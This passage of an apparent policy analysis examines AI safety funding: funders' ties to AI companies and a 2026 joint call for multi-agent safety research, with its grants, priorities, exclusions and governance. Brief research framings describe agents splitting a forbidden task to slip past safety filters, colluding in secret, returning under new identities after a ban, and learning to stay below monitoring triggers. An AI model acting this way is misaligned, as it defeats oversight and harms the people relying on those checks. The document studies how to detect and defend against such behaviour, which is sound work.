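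*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) presents having several funders as a way for the safety non-profit to stay independent. Its main supporters in 2025 included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund. Having several funders is probably safer than having only one, as Resolution did at the start. The announcement doesn't give each funder's share, though, so it's unclear whether FAR.AI could manage without the largest.

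Strauss and colleagues also trace much of the work on alignment and model testing to a philosophy that emphasizes unlikely catastrophes, and argue that it draws attention from harms people already suffer. Many safety researchers would reply that philanthropists funded this work because companies and universities had neglected it. That was a good reason when the field was tiny, but it is less persuasive now that companies publish heavily on alignment. A large charity could do more good by funding subjects that companies still neglect.

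Critics also worry about Coefficient Giving's ties to AI companies. In 2017 the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, granted OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the funder, joined OpenAI's board. The funder disclosed that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers who advised it, and that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, the sister of one of them, Dario Amodei. Dario and Daniela later helped found Anthropic, where Karnofsky went to work in 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic.

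Open Philanthropy replied that it disclosed these relationships, that close ties provide useful information, and that the board seat gave it a chance to improve OpenAI's approach to safety. Moskovitz has removed the most direct conflict of interest by moving his Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle, so he no longer stands to gain from them personally. But if those shares pay for future grants, the amount available to safety researchers will still rise and fall with Anthropic's value.

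None of this shows that Coefficient Giving has favoured Anthropic, and in such a small field nearly every knowledgeable person has some connection to a company. The funder could test the concern by asking people without such ties to review a sample of its decisions, including rejected proposals to study Anthropic's products. It could also let a committee that it appoints but can't overrule allocate part of its multi-agent budget. Its staff should know how such an arrangement works, because Coefficient Giving supports HEI's global programme.

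## The 2026 joint call for multi-agent safety research

On 11 June 2026 Google DeepMind, the government agency ARIA and two philanthropic funders, Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation, opened a call to address the shortage of tests in multi-agent safety, with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. The funders offered up to $10 million but didn't announce how much each would pay (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026).

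The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes two tiers of grants, each lasting one or two years. Tier 1 provides up to $300,000 for pilots and exploratory work, and Tier 2 provides $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious or collaborative projects. Applications closed on 8 August, just over eight weeks after the launch.

The funders expected to name the winners in autumn 2026. No awards appear to be public yet, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog listed none as of 26 October.

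### What $10 million can buy

| Mix of grants | Tier 1, at $300,000 | Tier 2, at $1 million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only small grants | 33 | 0 | $9.9 million |
| A mixture | 15 | 5 | $9.5 million |
| Only large grants | 0 | 10 | $10 million |

Schmidt Sciences caps indirect costs, such as a university's charge for buildings and administration, at 10% of any award. That leaves at least $270,000 of a full Tier 1 grant for research. If a postdoctoral researcher costs $120,000 a year, the grant pays for one person for two years and $30,000 of computing. A full Tier 2 grant pays for three people for two years and $180,000 of computing. The call would support about 30 junior researchers for two years whether the money went entirely to Tier 1 grants or entirely to Tier 2 grants.

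### Four priorities

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* divides the research into four areas. The funders stress the first, sandboxes and testbeds, because progress in the other three is hard to compare without them. They want environments where the most advanced models interact over long periods, with realistic tools, memory, budgets and ways to communicate. A testbed should handle many agents, reproduce the behaviour of leading models, contain anything dangerous and let other groups repeat an experiment. Its builders should be able to explain which real-world conditions its results apply to.

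The first two requirements are hard to meet together because leading models are expensive to run. If 1,000 agents each make 100 calls to a model at 2 cents a call, one run costs $2,000, and 50 runs cost $100,000, a third of a Tier 1 grant. The funders suggest training smaller models to imitate the large ones. That would cut the cost, but someone would have to check that groups of the smaller models behave like groups of the large ones.

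The science of agent networks covers how a group's behaviour depends on its size, its members and the connections between them. For example, agents might split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts, so that each part passes an individual agent's safety filter. This research would help the field decide what to measure. The field needs this help because, as Schmidt Sciences notes, some existing definitions of a "collective agent" require an impractical number of observations.

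Agent infrastructure means the systems that let agents identify themselves, build reputations and make binding commitments. The funders want researchers to attack and strengthen existing protocols, such as the A2A standard for communication between agents, because widely adopted ones are hard to replace. Some of these tests should be fairly easy to score, since a forged identity either gets past the checks or doesn't. But agents also create problems that are rare in human reputation systems. For example, a banned agent could return as a copy under a new name.

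The fourth area, oversight and control, includes detecting collusion, tracing failures to particular agents and stabilizing volatile networks. Researchers in this area could build a shared benchmark from recordings, which would cost less than a live testbed. A team could record thousands of interactions, plant secret collusion in some of them and withhold which ones. Other groups' detectors would gain points for catching collusion and lose points for false alarms. All the detectors would run on the same recordings, as systems did in DARPA's speech contests, so their scores wouldn't depend on who else entered. The drawback is that recorded agents can't adapt to a detector, whereas live ones might.

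### What the funders exclude

The funders exclude ten kinds of work. Some fall outside multi-agent safety research, such as the safety of individual agents, AI that helps people cooperate, and commercial products. They also exclude proposals to make agents more capable, unless safety is the main motive.

Other exclusions raise the standard of evidence. Researchers who train agents to cooperate must test the effect on a whole system, not just on one agent or a pair. They must also work with leading models in realistic conditions, or have a credible plan for extending their results to such models. These requirements should keep the field from settling on an easy test that has little bearing on real agents.

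The drawback is that simple games are cheap to run, quick to repeat and familiar to the game theorists the field wants to attract. A theorist with a good result about repeated bargaining would now need a partner who can run experiments on language models. The funders could have reduced this problem by introducing applicants to each other before the deadline, but the published process includes only two information webinars.

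### Three papers behind the agenda

The funders name three papers as their inspiration, each from one of the partners. Google DeepMind's is *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of agents instead of a single model. The paper calls this a patchwork AGI. In its example, four agents can produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One organizes the report, a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses them.

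This is a hypothesis, and the paper has no experiments to test it. The argument relies partly on individual models having large gaps in their abilities, and that part will weaken as models improve. The economic part depends less on those gaps. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a firm can save money by giving simple jobs to cheap, specialized agents even if one expensive model could do everything.

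Tomašev and colleagues propose running agents in a controlled market with four layers of defence: market rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. An agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a fee, because it makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone else. Before taking on a high-stakes job, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. A sudden burst of transactions would trigger a slowdown. Some triggers would remain secret so that agents couldn't learn to stay just below them.

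The other two papers are Hammond and colleagues' report on multi-agent risks and ARIA's Scaling Trust thesis, which is about secure agreements between agents. The table compares some of the topics in the three papers with those in the joint call.

| Topic | Whose paper raises it | Place in the call |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers and limits on agents' speed | Google DeepMind | Included |
| Abilities and goals that emerge in groups | Google DeepMind, Cooperative AI Foundation | Included |
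| Commitments that others can verify | ARIA, Cooperative AI Foundation | Included |
| Alignment of each individual agent | Google DeepMind | Excluded |
| Malicious instructions hidden in web pages | Google DeepMind | Excluded |
| Unequal access to agents and concentrated power | Google DeepMind, Cooperative AI Foundation | Excluded |
| Legal liability | Google DeepMind, Cooperative AI Foundation | Only technical aspects, such as tracing a failure |
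| Insurance | Google DeepMind | Not mentioned |
| Military uses | Cooperative AI Foundation | Not mentioned |
| Robots and secure hardware | ARIA | Not mentioned |

The call omits liability and concentrated power, both awkward subjects for a large AI company, which fits the evidence that sponsors steer research away from such questions. The omission could also be innocent, since the call is for technical research and the funders say other channels already cover some of the excluded topics. Google DeepMind's own researchers have also raised both subjects in public, which would be unlikely if the company wanted to suppress discussion of them. The omission still matters because a field that builds its first tests around this agenda will have better tools for detecting collusion than for assigning liability for the damage.

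The funders reject solutions that need a privileged overseer who controls every agent. This is in tension with Google DeepMind's paper, where Tomašev and colleagues argue for a central register of agents and the power to pause most of the market. The call includes circuit breakers, so applicants who propose them will have to explain who could operate one when the agents belong to different owners.

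The three papers are also less independent than they look, so together they provide less support for the agenda than three separately developed papers would. Matija Franklin and Sébastien Krier helped write both the Google DeepMind paper and the report by Hammond and colleagues, and seven of that report's 44 authors listed a Google DeepMind affiliation. ARIA's thesis takes one of its main examples, agents that negotiate pollution charges, from an essay by Krier. Such overlap isn't surprising among knowledgeable people in a small field.

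### Who decides and what winners must share

The funders published eight selection criteria. Most are standard, such as scientific quality, feasibility and cost. A more unusual one is whether a market or coordination failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves. This should screen out work that a developer would pay for anyway.

The process behind these criteria is much less clear.

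| Question | What the funders have published |
|---|---|
| Who reviews proposals? | No names and no description of a panel |
| Who decides? | The supporting organizations consider applications; no voting rule |
| What say does Google DeepMind have? | As a partner it can consider applications and attach conditions to projects it funds; nothing on scoring or vetoes |
| What must winners share? | Yearly progress and financial reports to Schmidt Sciences, on the awards it funds; no stated duty to release data or code |
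| Who owns the results? | Normally the recipient, unless a grant agreement sets other terms |
| Can a funder delay publication? | No stated rule |

Schmidt Sciences manages the call's operations but may not choose the projects. A researcher who wants to show that Google's agents collude can't tell from the call's terms whether Google staff will read the proposal. Some applicants may have chosen a safer subject for that reason, though there is no way to count how many.

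The Cooperative AI Foundation is only partly independent of Google DeepMind. Its main backing is a $15 million commitment from the philanthropic funder Macroscopic Ventures, but in late 2025 two of the foundation's six listed trustees and three of its seven listed advisers worked at least partly for Google DeepMind. These ties don't show that the company controls the foundation's choices, but they make it more important to name the reviewers, publish their conflicts of interest and guarantee in writing that no sponsor can block a paper.

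The lack of a sharing rule is a bigger problem for the testbeds. The funders welcome open tools, but a team could apparently build a testbed with this money and keep the code private. The call also doesn't guarantee access to Google DeepMind's models or to its records of real interactions between agents, which would help researchers check whether a testbed is realistic.

### What the foundation's earlier grants achieved

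The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded research on similar subjects since 2021. Its lists from December 2024 and July 2025 describe 17 grants worth roughly $3.7 million at recent exchange rates, and four more were still unpublished. The two largest were $500,000 each. One helped Vincent Conitzer start a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon to study the decision and game theory of cooperation between machines. The other went to Stanford researchers who study how people judge whether one agent has helped or hindered another.

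Several of these projects would probably not meet the joint call's criteria. Harvard received $213,707 for AI that assists negotiators in humanitarian crises, which now counts as AI for human cooperation. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute received 373,000 Swedish kronor, under $40,000, to study how interactions between agents could threaten international security. That project was meant to inform diplomats, so it would probably not be technical enough.

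Four of the 17 grants, worth about $1.2 million together, paid for tests or measures of cooperation:

- $134,175 for a contest based on DeepMind's Melting Pot test
- $450,000 for a benchmark of how language models negotiate and cooperate in conversation with people
- $347,424 for ways to measure cooperation among competing AI systems
- $293,574 for research on cooperative norms, including the GovSim resource-sharing benchmark

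The Melting Pot contest was the cheapest of the four and has the clearest result. It drew 672 submissions from 117 teams with a prize pool of only $10,000. This was possible because DeepMind had already built the underlying test, so the grant paid for new scenarios and a competition. The foundation's 2024 contest, which used DeepMind's Concordia software, drew 878 submissions from 197 participants. These figures show that people will use a common test if someone organizes a contest around it, but not whether the participants stayed in the field or whether the best entries worked elsewhere.

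Writing for the foundation, Tilli (2025) cautions in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that many of the projects were unfinished and that it was too early to judge their long-term effect.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, most proposals in 2024 were outside the programme's scope. The foundation funded three proposals, for about £660,000, and was waiting for revisions to two more. It spent less than half its budget. It funded no proposal without revisions or conditions, and several promising applicants it had encouraged to try again did not.

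The foundation had also left the main decisions to outside researchers. They knew the subject well, but grantmaking wasn't their priority, and the group changed from round to round. Nobody was clearly accountable for the choices or learned much from earlier ones. For 2025, the foundation moved decisions to its own staff, listed specific research areas, added grants of up to £100,000 for early-career researchers and asked for a short proposal first. It also gave less feedback because it had found that rejected applicants tended to read any comments as encouragement.

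The joint call follows some of this advice. It describes its scope in detail, and applicants could ask about it in the webinars. But the published process has a single deadline and no short first stage, so most unsuccessful applicants will probably have written full proposals. With several organizations considering applications, responsibility could also become unclear again.

There may not be enough good proposals, either. The call offers about twelve times what the foundation managed to award in 2024. Interest in AI agents has grown a lot since then, and Google DeepMind's name will have attracted people who had never heard of the foundation. Still, the number of strong applicants would have to grow very fast to use all the money. The funders sensibly promised "up to" $10 million, which lets them hold money back instead of lowering their standards.

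### One testbed or several?

As written, the call is more likely to produce several separate testbeds than a common one. Each team will want to publish its own environment, and a university group gains little by spending a year improving another team's. The foundation's earlier grants followed this pattern, funding four projects on tests or measures with no announced plan to make their results comparable.

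Suppose the funders choose the mixture in the first table. Five teams build testbeds with $1 million each, and 15 teams develop detectors, protocols or theories with $300,000 each. If each of the 15 teams picks one testbed at random, any two have a one-in-five chance of picking the same testbed. Researchers could then directly compare only about 21 of the 105 possible pairs of methods.

Running every method on every testbed would solve this, but without a shared interface it would take 15 × 5 = 75 separate connections. At two weeks each, that is 150 weeks. With a shared interface, each method and each testbed connects once, which takes 20 connections and 40 weeks. The interface would specify how an agent receives a task, sends a message, makes a payment and records what it did. The funders invite proposals for tools that connect testbeds, but they don't require anyone to use the tools.

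An agent's score depends on its partners, so comparing scores across testbeds would require the same reference agents and at least one common task, as well as a shared interface. Someone has to choose these before five teams make incompatible choices. The $500,000 left unspent in the mixture above would pay a coordinator for well over a year, even at the $350,000 per person that a focused research organization typically spends each year. The Cooperative AI Foundation could do this job, since it has already organized contests in which many teams faced the same test.

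The award schedule is another difficulty, because the funders expect the other three areas to build on the testbeds but plan to announce all the awards in the same season. If a testbed takes nine months to build and everyone starts together, a one-year project on oversight would have three months to use it. The funders could fund the testbed teams first and the rest later. Alternatively, the other teams could start with existing software such as Concordia, or with ARIA's Arena once it opens.

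The call doesn't guarantee that a successful testbed will continue after its grant ends. Schmidt Sciences funds multi-year projects one year at a time and continues them if they make good progress. It could therefore stop funding an unused testbed after the first year, but even the longest grants end after two years, and extensions without extra money are not guaranteed. Its answers to applicants mention flexible funding for about three years, which doesn't match the limits in the call.

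Holding back $2 million would help more. At the same $350,000 per person a year, it would keep two engineers working on the best testbed for almost three years after its grant ended. The funders could choose that testbed by counting how many groups with no ties to its builders had used it. They would have to make six or seven fewer Tier 1 grants in the first round, which is a real loss in a field that needs newcomers. The trade is probably worthwhile, because newcomers will otherwise have to build their own tests.

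The funders can still make most of these changes. They reserved the right to add conditions to each award, so they could require testbed teams to release their code, support a common interface and run the same reference agents. Schmidt Sciences could then check whether its teams had done so before paying for the second year.
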